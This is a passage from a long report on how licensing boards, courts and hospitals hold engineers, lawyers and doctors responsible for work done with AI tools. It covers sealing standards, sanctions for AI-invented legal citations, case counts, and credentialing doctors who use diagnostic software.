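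The board accepted the tool for the plans but not how Engineer A used it, because Engineer A sealed them without maintaining responsible charge. It reasoned that engineers should guide AI as they would an intern, by setting constraints, challenging its recommendations and understanding the result before accepting it. The board drew on two of its older opinions. In Case 90-6 it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design, and in Case 98-3 it had condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM that promised point-and-click design and then offered services in an unfamiliar field.

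The board's reasoning about the report is in some tension with the NSPE definition of responsible charge that it quotes. That definition excludes reviewing documents after preparation "without involvement in the design and development process", and the AI wrote the first draft of the report too. The best reconciliation is that Engineer A had monitored the site for over a year and had chosen the information, so the engineering judgment came before the text.

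The board also wavered on disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to credit other people's work, but it concluded that engineers did not have to tell the client unless the contract required it. It only encouraged them to consider doing so.

### What boards require

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool, and the board saw no need for a new rule. Engineers must review the AI's output, stay within their competence and protect client data. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers likewise told engineers in its newsletter that AI can assist them but cannot replace their judgment or accountability.

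Under the 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* from North Carolina's licensing board, an engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", must verify the input data, and should keep records of inputs, methods and checks.

In August 2025, NCEES delegates adopted a position statement on AI (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). It calls for independent checks before anyone uses an AI result and urges state boards to write their own rules. The statement is not binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026 and noted that it was not part of Idaho law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026).

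Canada's provinces and territories regulate engineers separately, and the most detailed guidance on AI among their regulators comes from Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL). Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails, and record its version. Engineers cannot use software as a defence in a disciplinary case, and ignoring the guideline could itself lead to discipline.

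| Body | Checks and records | Competence | Telling the client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Review of outputs; no special records | In the engineering subject | Not covered |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Ability to reproduce outputs; detailed records | In the subject and the tool's limits | Not covered |
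| NCEES statement, as sent out in Idaho | Independent checks; documented methods, data and assumptions | In the subject and the tool's limits | Not covered |
| PEGNL | Independent verification; auditable records, including tool version | In the subject and the tool's limits, with training if necessary | Required if AI materially influences the work |
| NSPE | Rigorous verification | In the subject; tool output understood and challenged | Encouraged, unless the contract requires it |

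Britain has no engineer's seal, and the law lets anyone practise most kinds of engineering. The Engineering Council controls the title of Chartered Engineer, which clients often ask for, but the title is not a licence. The nearest British equivalent to the Canadian guideline is a rule for surveyors. Since March 2026 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members to tell clients in writing before using AI on work where it could materially affect the result, and to record their judgment of how reliable the output is.

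Recent disciplinary cases have concerned kinds of misconduct that existed before AI assistants. After a hearing in January 2026, the Oklahoma engineering board concluded that a firm without a current licence had told clients and permitting authorities that engineering plans were prepared under responsible charge. A former employee told the board that the plans were not his work. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Joseph Simmons, PE* (2025) records a $1,000 fine for sealing deficient structural documents for a duplex. The board also barred the engineer from structural work until he passed a 16-hour exam, after which his projects would be reviewed. Its *Final Order George Freijo, PE* (2026) imposed a similar penalty over a fire-alarm design for a condominium.

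None of these cases mentions AI. In the Florida structural case the charge was negligence, so the board only had to show that the sealed documents were deficient. It could bring the same charge against an engineer whose AI assistant made the mistake, without deciding whether the engineer had responsible charge. Lawyers have a similar duty to verify what they file.

### What checking costs

Checking everything independently may take almost as long as doing the work. Suppose the gymnasium roof takes 40 hours to design without AI, 30 for engineering and 10 for drafting. If the AI produces a full design in minutes and the engineer then meets the standard for a successor, she repeats the 30 hours of engineering and saves only 10. If she instead spends 6 hours on selected checks, she saves 34 but relies on the model for most of the design. North Carolina's wording avoids this choice, since an engineer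 can be capable of reproducing a result without doing so.

Some checks take far less work than the design. The Sleipner calculation takes a few minutes, and a conventional program can quickly test whether each beam in a finished frame is strong enough. Omissions are harder to find. Engineer A's plans lacked safety features, and a reviewer can notice a missing feature only if they know independently what the plans should contain. Repeating a calculation doesn't help much if the checker copies its assumptions. At Hartford, a second engineer who accepted the assumption of 15-foot bracing would have confirmed the original answer.

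Clients already pay for a full independent check of the riskiest structures. On major British bridges, a separate organisation checks the design without using the designer's calculations. Clients could require the same for AI-generated designs, but few would pay for it on a gymnasium roof, and the check would reduce or eliminate the savings from using AI.

The other difficulty is that no one can trace the reasoning of a generative model. A conventional program applies known equations to recorded inputs, so the Hartford investigators could find the wrong assumption years after the designers made it. A generative model can write an explanation of its design, but the explanation may not describe how the model produced the design, and the same request may produce a different design next time. PEGNL accepts that engineers cannot inspect most tools of this kind and asks for more human review to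 compensate, which adds work to a part of the process that is already expensive.

An engineer can recover some traceability by having the AI prepare the input for a conventional analysis program, whose calculations are reproducible. The AI would still decide what to model, which is where the Hartford and Sleipner designers went wrong, so the engineer would do best to decide that herself.

Boards also assume that engineers keep the skill to check the software's work, but under the model rules engineers renew their licences much as doctors do, by logging hours of training. NCEES president Elizabeth Beckett wrote in its *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that a licensing system designed today would probably check skills continually. For now, an engineer who has lost her skills after relying on AI for ten years could still meet North Carolina's requirement on paper, and her board would probably find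 out only after a complaint.

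## How courts and bars treat lawyers who file AI errors

A lawyer's signature on a court document serves much the same purpose as an engineer's seal, but judges have had to decide what the signature means when software did the work far more often than engineering boards have. Since 2023, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about AI errors in court filings. Most concern hallucinations, which are plausible inventions by an AI model, such as a court ruling that never existed. No other profession has a comparable body of decided cases.

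### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every motion and brief in an American federal trial court. By presenting the document, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer must have formed that belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who has never looked up a case has not inquired into whether it exists, even if the software that supplied it ran its own checks.

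A judge can punish a breach with a fine, an order to pay some of the opponent's legal costs, or a non-financial order such as extra training, but the penalty should be no harsher than deterrence requires. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. A judge can also act without a request from the opponent, as judges usually do when a filing cites invented cases. Law firms normally share responsibility for their lawyers' breaches. State courts have similar rules. When a lawyer blamed AI for false quotations, a Texas judge said she was "pinning my sanctions on your signature", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025).

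The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) that a lawyer's violation occurs when the lawyer signs and files a document, not during research and drafting. The rules do not regulate how a lawyer produces a brief, so a lawyer may file one written entirely by a machine, provided the lawyer has read and checked everything it cites. Engineers face a stricter standard, called responsible charge, which requires them to take part in the work before it is finished.

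The looser standard works because part of the check is quick and reliable. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists. A lawyer who makes that check catches nearly every invented case, so d in the error model used earlier for radiologists is close to 1. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer because the lawyer has to read it.

### The first penalties

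Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research the reply, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had written.

In his 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions. He did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline, which Above the Law noted with some surprise.

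That November, Colorado's disciplinary judge gave a harsher penalty to a lawyer who had found fake cases in his motion before the hearing, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. The judge suspended him for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five invented cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had filed documents in an £89 million claim with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. He had relied on research his client did using AI. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison, but chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were doubts about her supervision. It warned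 that lawyers in later cases should not expect the same restraint.

A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, sanctioned three lawyers defending the state's former prison commissioner after one of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. She wrote that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not working. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to show her ruling to their other clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases. She did not punish their firm, which had a policy on AI and had investigated promptly.

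### The decisions of 2026

Federal appeals courts began to set out general rules in 2026. In February, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and rejected ignorance as an excuse, given years of news stories, training sessions and warnings from judges. The court also observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations attributed to real cases (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In April, the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, which involved a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product sold to lawyers by the owner of the legal database Westlaw. The court held that lawyers have a duty to verify whatever tool they use, and listed six steps for meeting it.

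*LNU v. Blanche* has the fullest reasoning. In this asylum appeal, a California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The opening brief contained two invented cases and two false quotations. The managing lawyer told the court that the invented cases were typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but these did not support the argument. At the hearing, a colleague repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

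The Ninth Circuit fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had pointed out that their firm prohibited AI, but this did not help them because nobody had checked whether the writers obeyed the ban, and reading the cited cases would have exposed the errors whatever their cause.

One court's penalty can lead other courts to restrict the same lawyer. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended one of the two lawyers from the immigration courts for the same six months. He argued that disclosure and verification requirements would protect the public well enough and that his clients would suffer, but under the board's rules a federal court's suspension is presumed to carry over. Calvert describes a Massachusetts judge who, in May 2026, refused to admit a lawyer from the national firm Morgan & Morgan for a single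 case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned the lawyer the year before over eight invented cases.

Five days after the Ninth Circuit's order, a federal judge in Mississippi found invented citations in both sides' briefs in a legal-fee dispute. According to the law firm Steptoe, she disqualified all four of the lawyers involved and imposed a two-year ban on appearing in her district on the two who came from other states. The largest sum on record in a case involving an American lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. The lawyers in that case had deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported.

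Large firms and government lawyers have made the same mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious American firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that the case came from an AI answer produced by an ordinary internet search. A lawyer can therefore rely on AI without choosing to use it.

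### Counting the cases

Case counts usually come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction from court documents. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he calls a judgment call. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells a tool that checks citations, though he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases.

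Lawyers account for about two in five of the American entries. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it listed 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' cases break down as follows:

| Lawyers' cases in the United States | Number |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
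| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |
| Marked as leading to a professional sanction | 116 |
| With a fine or costs order above $1 | 158 |
| With a fine or costs order of $5,000 or more | 69 |

The median sum was $3,000. Most entries do not identify the AI tool. Of the 117 that do, about half list ChatGPT and 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers, so buying a specialist tool does not remove the risk.

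The classification looks reliable. A researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) checked 117 American entries attributed to lawyers and their staff and found only three that had to be removed, two because the litigants had represented themselves and one because it was a duplicate. Coverage outside the United States is patchier. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 published judgments in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a barrister's tracker of suspected and confirmed cases across the United Kingdom reached 100 in October.

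These counts don't show how often lawyers file AI errors, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many documents lawyers file with the help of AI.

### What the professional rules require

Courts can sanction lawyers for errors that reach them, but professional conduct rules also cover advice, contracts and all other private legal work. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body whose model rules most states have adapted. In July 2024, it applied those model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, though state bars may take a different position.

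The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, but they needn't be experts. Vaquill quotes a passage saying that how much they must check "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer might check a contract summary more lightly if the tool has been accurate on similar contracts. Court citations don't allow lighter checking, because the duty of candour forbids lawyers from making false statements of law to a judge and requires them to correct any they have made.

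Managers must set clear AI policies and train their staff, and their duty to supervise also covers outside vendors. To protect confidentiality, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type, since the information could resurface in someone else's answer. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough to establish that consent.

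The rule on fees affects everyday practice most. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they worked. If a tool drafts a document after 15 minutes of instructions, the lawyer can charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the five hours the job used to take. The ABA's committee added that a fixed fee set for the slower method may become unreasonable.

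States have mostly followed the ABA on checking AI output but differ more on fees. Texas's Opinion 705 (2025) and California's practical guidance both bar hourly lawyers from charging for time that AI saved. Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 is more lenient on fixed fees and lets a lawyer keep a fee that reflects the value of the work, even if AI made it quicker. Virginia's view seems fairer to a lawyer whose skill makes the quick draft usable, but clients will rarely know how long the work took.

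English regulators have relied on their existing codes. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires solicitors to keep their skills up to date, not to mislead the court, and to remain accountable for work they delegate. It applied the same principle of accountability when it authorised a law firm that uses AI to deliver its services. The Bar Standards Board forbids barristers to mislead a court knowingly or recklessly, and a barrister who cites a case without looking it up can fairly be called reckless. In *Ayinde* the High Court reviewed the professional bodies' guidance and concluded that guidance alone was not enough. It asked heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers follow the guidance.

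### Sanction, discipline and malpractice

A fake citation can have three separate legal consequences. A court sanction protects the court and sometimes compensates the opponent for the time spent searching for cases that don't exist. Bar discipline protects future clients by restricting or withdrawing the lawyer's licence. A malpractice claim compensates the lawyer's own client.

One Cleveland lawyer has faced a court fine, a malpractice judgment and suspension, though the malpractice claim did not involve AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When told to produce them, she sent the federal court 1,395 pages of other cases, and she admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025. Separately, a couple she had represented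 in a dispute over a roof won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid none of the penalties. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely that November over these and other matters.

Published malpractice judgments over AI citations are rare, if any exist, mainly because causation is hard to prove. In most American states the client has to prove a "case within a case", meaning that the original claim would probably have succeeded, or brought in more money, if the lawyer had done the work properly. A fake citation often doesn't affect the outcome, because judges usually disregard the invented cases and decide the dispute on the real law. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite their hallucinations "because they were right on the merits" (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).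 The asylum seekers in *LNU v. Blanche* won their appeal. Mata lost because he missed the Montreal Convention's two-year limit, which honest research would not have changed. If a lawyer had caused the delay, Mata would have had a stronger malpractice claim over the delay than over the fake citations.

Suppose a lawyer's fake citations lead a judge to throw out a claim worth $200,000 in the US or £200,000 in England. If the claim had a 40% chance of success, the American client gets nothing, because the claim would probably have failed anyway. If it had a 60% chance, the client can recover the full $200,000. When a solicitor's negligence costs a client a lawsuit, English courts usually value the lost chance itself, so the awards would be about £80,000 and £120,000. English law is less generous to patients, as *Gregg v Scott* showed.

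Clients have the strongest claims against their lawyers when the lawyer's misconduct ended their case. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit struck a brief that cited two invented cases and misrepresented 13 others, and dismissed the appeal. A New York federal judge has since imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Even these clients have to show that they had a good case. Others may recover what they paid for a worthless brief.

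### Honest reliance and deceit

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who honestly trusted the software deserves the same treatment as someone who lied about it. The case for equal treatment is that the harm is the same, since the judge wastes as much time looking for the invented case and the opponent pays the same bill. In 2024, a lawyer who had cited 19 invented rulings blamed a database, and Spain's Constitutional Court held that the source of the error did not matter because the lawyer had a duty to check. Rule 11 also supports equal treatment, since it requires a reasonable inquiry whether or not the lawyer meant well.

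But intent matters for the more serious penalties. In the New York federal courts, a judge who sanctions a lawyer under Rule 11 without a request from the opponent must find bad faith. In *Mata*, Castel found it in the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" of the truth and their false statements. English contempt proceedings depend on what the lawyer knew. In *Ayinde*, the barrister met the threshold for contempt, but the solicitor who had trusted his client's research did not.

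Many American courts treat filing an unchecked citation and later lying about it as separate breaches, and punish the lie more heavily. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit attributed the severity of its penalty to the two lawyers' repeated lack of candour. An Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer in July 2026 after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) reports that this may be the first Canadian suspension connected with AI.

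This seems the right approach, because courts depend on lawyers to report their own errors. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers never flagged the invented cases in their answering brief. If lawyers were punished as harshly for admitting errors as for being caught, fewer would admit them. The same reasoning counts against partial corrections. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place.

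But candour doesn't guarantee leniency. The lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn* who had used ChatGPT admitted it promptly and was still removed from the case. In 2024 an Australian judge accepted a lawyer's apology and noted his cooperation, but referred him to the regulator, which later barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years. Other judges are more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton dissented and wanted sanctions.

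### Whether the penalties work

New cases in Charlotin's database fell 19% over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth.

Some of the decline is probably due to slow reporting. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but it lists only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so dozens of the new entries must be older decisions reported late. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too. The quarterly totals also combine lawyers with people representing themselves, so they don't show whether lawyers have become more careful.

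If the decline is real, sanctions may not be the main cause. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which invent fewer cases. That would also explain why the remaining errors are harder to see. The Ninth Circuit distinguished fabrications from inaccuracies, where the case is real but doesn't support the point. It warned that inaccuracies may do more damage in the long run because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. The number of fake cases could therefore fall while the number of misleading briefs stays about the same.

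Simple arithmetic suggests why small fines would deter so little. Suppose that checking a brief properly takes five hours, worth $1,500 to a lawyer on a fixed fee, that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that someone notices half of them. The chance of being caught is then 2.5% per brief. At the median penalty of $3,000, the expected cost of not checking is $75. If the lawyer instead risks a six-month suspension that would cost $100,000 in income, the expected cost is $2,500, and checking is worth the time. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the embarrassment and the lost clients. But the example supports Manasco's view that fines alone are too weak, and the move towards suspensions since then. Noticing more errors would help as much as raising penalties. A court that ran every citation through a database on arrival could catch nearly all invented cases.

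Some judges want lawyers to certify separately that a person has checked any AI-generated text. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring this in all its cases but declined, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement only on a firm it had sanctioned. A general rule would add little, because a lawyer's signature on a filing already certifies a reasonable inquiry. For a firm that has already failed to check, though, a separate certificate would keep it from later claiming ignorance.

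### A duty to use AI

*From Enhancement to Dependency* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a double bind in which professionals may be liable both for misusing AI and for failing to use it. The ABA's committee wrote in Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers may eventually have to use such tools to do some tasks competently, but it did not claim that they already had to.

Pressure on lawyers to use AI is likely to come through fee disputes before malpractice claims. A client who learns that ten hours of document review would have taken one hour with a standard tool can argue that the bill was unreasonable, without proving that the work was bad. Judges can apply the same reasoning when they decide how much of the winner's legal bill the loser must pay. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), an Ontario judge reduced a claim for costs and remarked that AI would have significantly cut the lawyers'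 preparation time.

A malpractice claim would be harder to prove. The client would have to show that reasonably competent lawyers in that field now use the tool for that task, and surveys of AI use across the whole profession do not establish this. The client would also have to prove that the tool would have found the missing precedent or clause, and that finding it would have changed the result. Rerunning the tool might provide that evidence, as it might for a missed tumour. The lawyer could answer that using AI also carries risks, as in the trial where a reasoning model improved law students' analysis but also introduced invented material. A lawyer whose client had refused consent to put confidential papers into the tool would have an even stronger defence.

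The claim is most plausible for narrow tasks where a tool is clearly better and its output is easy to check, such as searching a million emails for relevant ones or confirming that every case in a brief exists. A careful lawyer might soon be expected to run an automated citation checker on every brief before signing it, even one written without AI.

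## How medical boards and hospitals authorise doctors to use AI

Medical boards have mostly written guidance on AI, while judges have sanctioned many lawyers over AI errors. This may be because an invented court citation is easy to expose, whereas a missed tumour may take a year to come to light, and the patient's record may not show that software was used. Hospitals settle more of the practical questions, since they buy the software and decide which doctors may perform which procedures.

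### What boards expect of doctors

The main American text is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards. Delegates from the state boards adopted it that April, but it does not bind any board. The Federation reasons that boards regulate doctors, not tools, so a doctor who uses AI is responsible for any harm that results.

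Under the guidance, doctors should know enough about a tool's design, training data and outputs to judge its reliability. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to explain why, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects a recommendation should record the reason, which should normally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. Doctors also cannot ignore the output, because the record has to show how they used it.

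These duties make it slightly easier to agree with the software than to disagree, because the doctor must document disagreement but need only be ready to explain agreement. Suppose the software marks 8 of the 100 mammograms that the hypothetical radiologist reads in a day, and she dismisses 7 of the marks as harmless. She must write 7 notes, but she writes none for the 92 unmarked scans if she agrees that they are clear. A tired doctor might order a few needless follow-up scans to avoid writing the notes.

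The Federation does not want boards to ban tools whose reasoning nobody can trace, but it expects doctors to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI arrived at its recommendation. This is a demanding standard because a radiologist can explain why a shadow on a scan worries her but can only guess why the software marked it. Boards would do better to judge her on her own reading of the image.

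The Federation warns that relying too much on AI can weaken doctors' skills. It recommends continuing education but does not propose that boards test doctors without the software. It says the hospitals and insurers that choose the tools should train doctors, show them reports on how each tool performs, and review the tools regularly.

### State laws and discipline

By June 2025, 17 states had laws on AI in health care, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). Laws in this area cover chatbots and insurers as well as doctors.

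The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence "regardless of the use of artificial intelligence", review all records created with AI, and tell their patients they are using it. Using AI therefore does not add to the tasks a licence allows, which matters less to doctors, whose licences are already broad, than to podiatrists or nurses. A regulator can suspend or revoke the licence of someone who breaks the law three or more times, and the state can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The law does not require practitioners to show that they can use AI well.

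A second Texas law, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers to clearly disclose AI use in diagnosis or treatment when care begins, except in emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the first law does not specify how doctors should tell patients about AI use.

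A California law that took effect in January 2025 covers clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must label the messages as AI-generated and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read the messages first. The Medical Board of California alerted doctors to the law in its newsletter.

Published orders in which a medical board punished a doctor for misusing AI are hard to find. A lawyer at the Federation reviewed the public minutes of 63 medical and osteopathic boards and found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023. Most had got no further than "awareness". The lawyer presented these findings, as personal views, in slides for the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), and also asked boards whether they would recognise a complaint about AI if they received one.

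Medical boards and hospitals might not authorise doctors to use AI, because a board can discipline a doctor for poor care or poor records without asking what caused them. American boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate records, before AI programs began to draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. Doctors Manitoba reported that one such program added a symptom the patient had denied, and reminded its members that they are responsible for the accuracy of their notes, whoever or whatever drafted them.

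The nearest thing to a sanction is a case from Australia. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI and accountability in physiotherapy* describes how physiotherapists used AI to write reports supporting a claim for disability benefits. They told the tribunal that they had reviewed the reports, but one could not explain why hers mentioned a "rural" location. The tribunal found the reports unreliable and upheld the refusal of extra support, so the physiotherapists' carelessness immediately harmed the patient.

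### Psychologists and Australian practitioners

The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards' *AI in Psychology Regulation Across Six U.S. and Canadian Boards* reports that all six regulators hold the psychologist accountable, as medical boards do with doctors. The regulators differ on which tasks psychologists may give to AI. Quebec's regulator has no prohibition and relies on clinical judgment, while Arizona's board has not endorsed AI for diagnosis, risk assessment or giving psychological tests. To judge responsibility, Quebec's regulator would consider factors including the psychologist's training in the tool, the tool's validity, and whether a person verified the output.

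ASPPB's *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment* reports that many psychology boards would rather not write AI rules because they feel they lack the knowledge. In the same article, Gabriel Cline, a Missouri psychologist, describes an AI system that repeatedly produced wrong test results. He noticed because he knew the tests, and he thinks he might have accepted the results otherwise.

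Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, advises in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* that practitioners should at least read a tool's product information, including its intended use and the situations where they should not use it. The user or the organisation should also test the tool before using it on patients, even if the device regulator has approved it. How much practitioners should tell patients depends on the tool. They need not explain the technical workings of image-reading software, but should explain more about a program that records consultations.

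### How a hospital decides who may do what

A hospital checks a doctor in four steps, and AI complicates each of them.

In initial credentialing, the hospital verifies the applicant's licence, training, certification and history. A reference or case log from the applicant's previous hospital may describe performance that depended on software the new hospital does not have. The new hospital could ask which AI assistants the applicant used, for how long, and what results the applicant had without them.

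The hospital then grants privileges. It can treat a mammography assistant as ordinary equipment covered by the existing privilege to read mammograms, or require a separate permission, as hospitals commonly do for surgical robots. Requiring one for every program would be unmanageable, but for the few tools that strongly affect a diagnosis, a hospital could grant two privileges, one for reading with the software and one for reading without it.

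A proctor, usually an experienced colleague, then supervises the newcomer's first cases by watching them work or rereading their scans. With AI, the proctor mostly needs to see what the newcomer does when the software is wrong, and ordinary cases seldom show this. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 12% of cancers, a batch of 100 scans contains 0.6 cancers on average, and only about one batch in 14 includes a cancer the software missed. The hospital would therefore have to add old scans that the software is known to get wrong.

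The last step is continuing review. American mammography has unusually strict federal rules. A radiologist must read at least 960 mammograms every two years and have eight hours of training before using a new kind of mammography, such as three-dimensional imaging. Each facility must compare its radiologists' findings with biopsy results every year. But a reading counts the same whether or not the radiologist used AI, so the audit does not separate radiologists' performance with AI from their skill without it.

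All four steps cover only the tools the hospital knows about. AusDoc's *GP registrar who uploaded referral letter to ChatGPT nearly loses their job* describes an Australian trainee who used ChatGPT to polish referral letters without checking the practice's AI policy.

### Measuring skill with and without the software

To see both kinds of performance, a hospital would need to record the following for each scan:

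- whether the software was running, and which version
- what it marked
- what the radiologist concluded before seeing the marks
- what she concluded afterwards
- whether the woman turned out to have cancer

The conference slides similarly recommend recording "what the tool produced and what the human changed". Hiding the tool's marks until the radiologist has entered her own view would give the hospital an unaided reading of every scan. But it would take time, and she might look less carefully if she knew she would see the marks afterwards.

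Even perfect records would not reveal much about one person, because cancers are rare in screening. If she reads 5,000 scans a year and 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, she sees about 30 cancers. The margin of error around a detection rate p measured on n cancers is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the invented radiologist's unaided rate of 75%, this gives:

| Evidence of unaided skill | Cancers | Margin of error |
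| --- | --- | --- |
| One year in which the software is off one day in ten | 3 | Too few to estimate |
| One year of recording her view before the marks appear | 30 | ±15 points |
| A test on old scans that include 100 known cancers | 100 | ±8 points |
| One year of such first views from ten radiologists together | 300 | ±5 points |

The radiologist's gain from the software is 10 points, which is too small for a year of her own work to show reliably. The hospital could find out within a year whether its radiologists as a group were losing skill. To learn whether she was, it would need to test her on old scans, and she would probably search those harder than she does on a normal day.

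### The surgical robot

Hospitals faced a similar problem when surgeons began to operate with robots. In 2008 a urologist at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci robot, made by Intuitive Surgical. Intuitive required surgeons to complete its training, including two operations under a proctor. The hospital gave them credentials after those two, according to the law firm Schwabe.

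Taylor's operation was the surgeon's first robotic prostatectomy without a proctor. According to Bennett Bigelow & Leedom's *Dangerous Medical Device Manufacturers Owe Legal Duty to Warn Hospital*, Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had had three earlier operations on his lower abdomen. This made him a hard case for a beginner. His rectum tore during the operation, and he suffered serious complications. He died four years later, and a physician testified that the complications had hastened his death.

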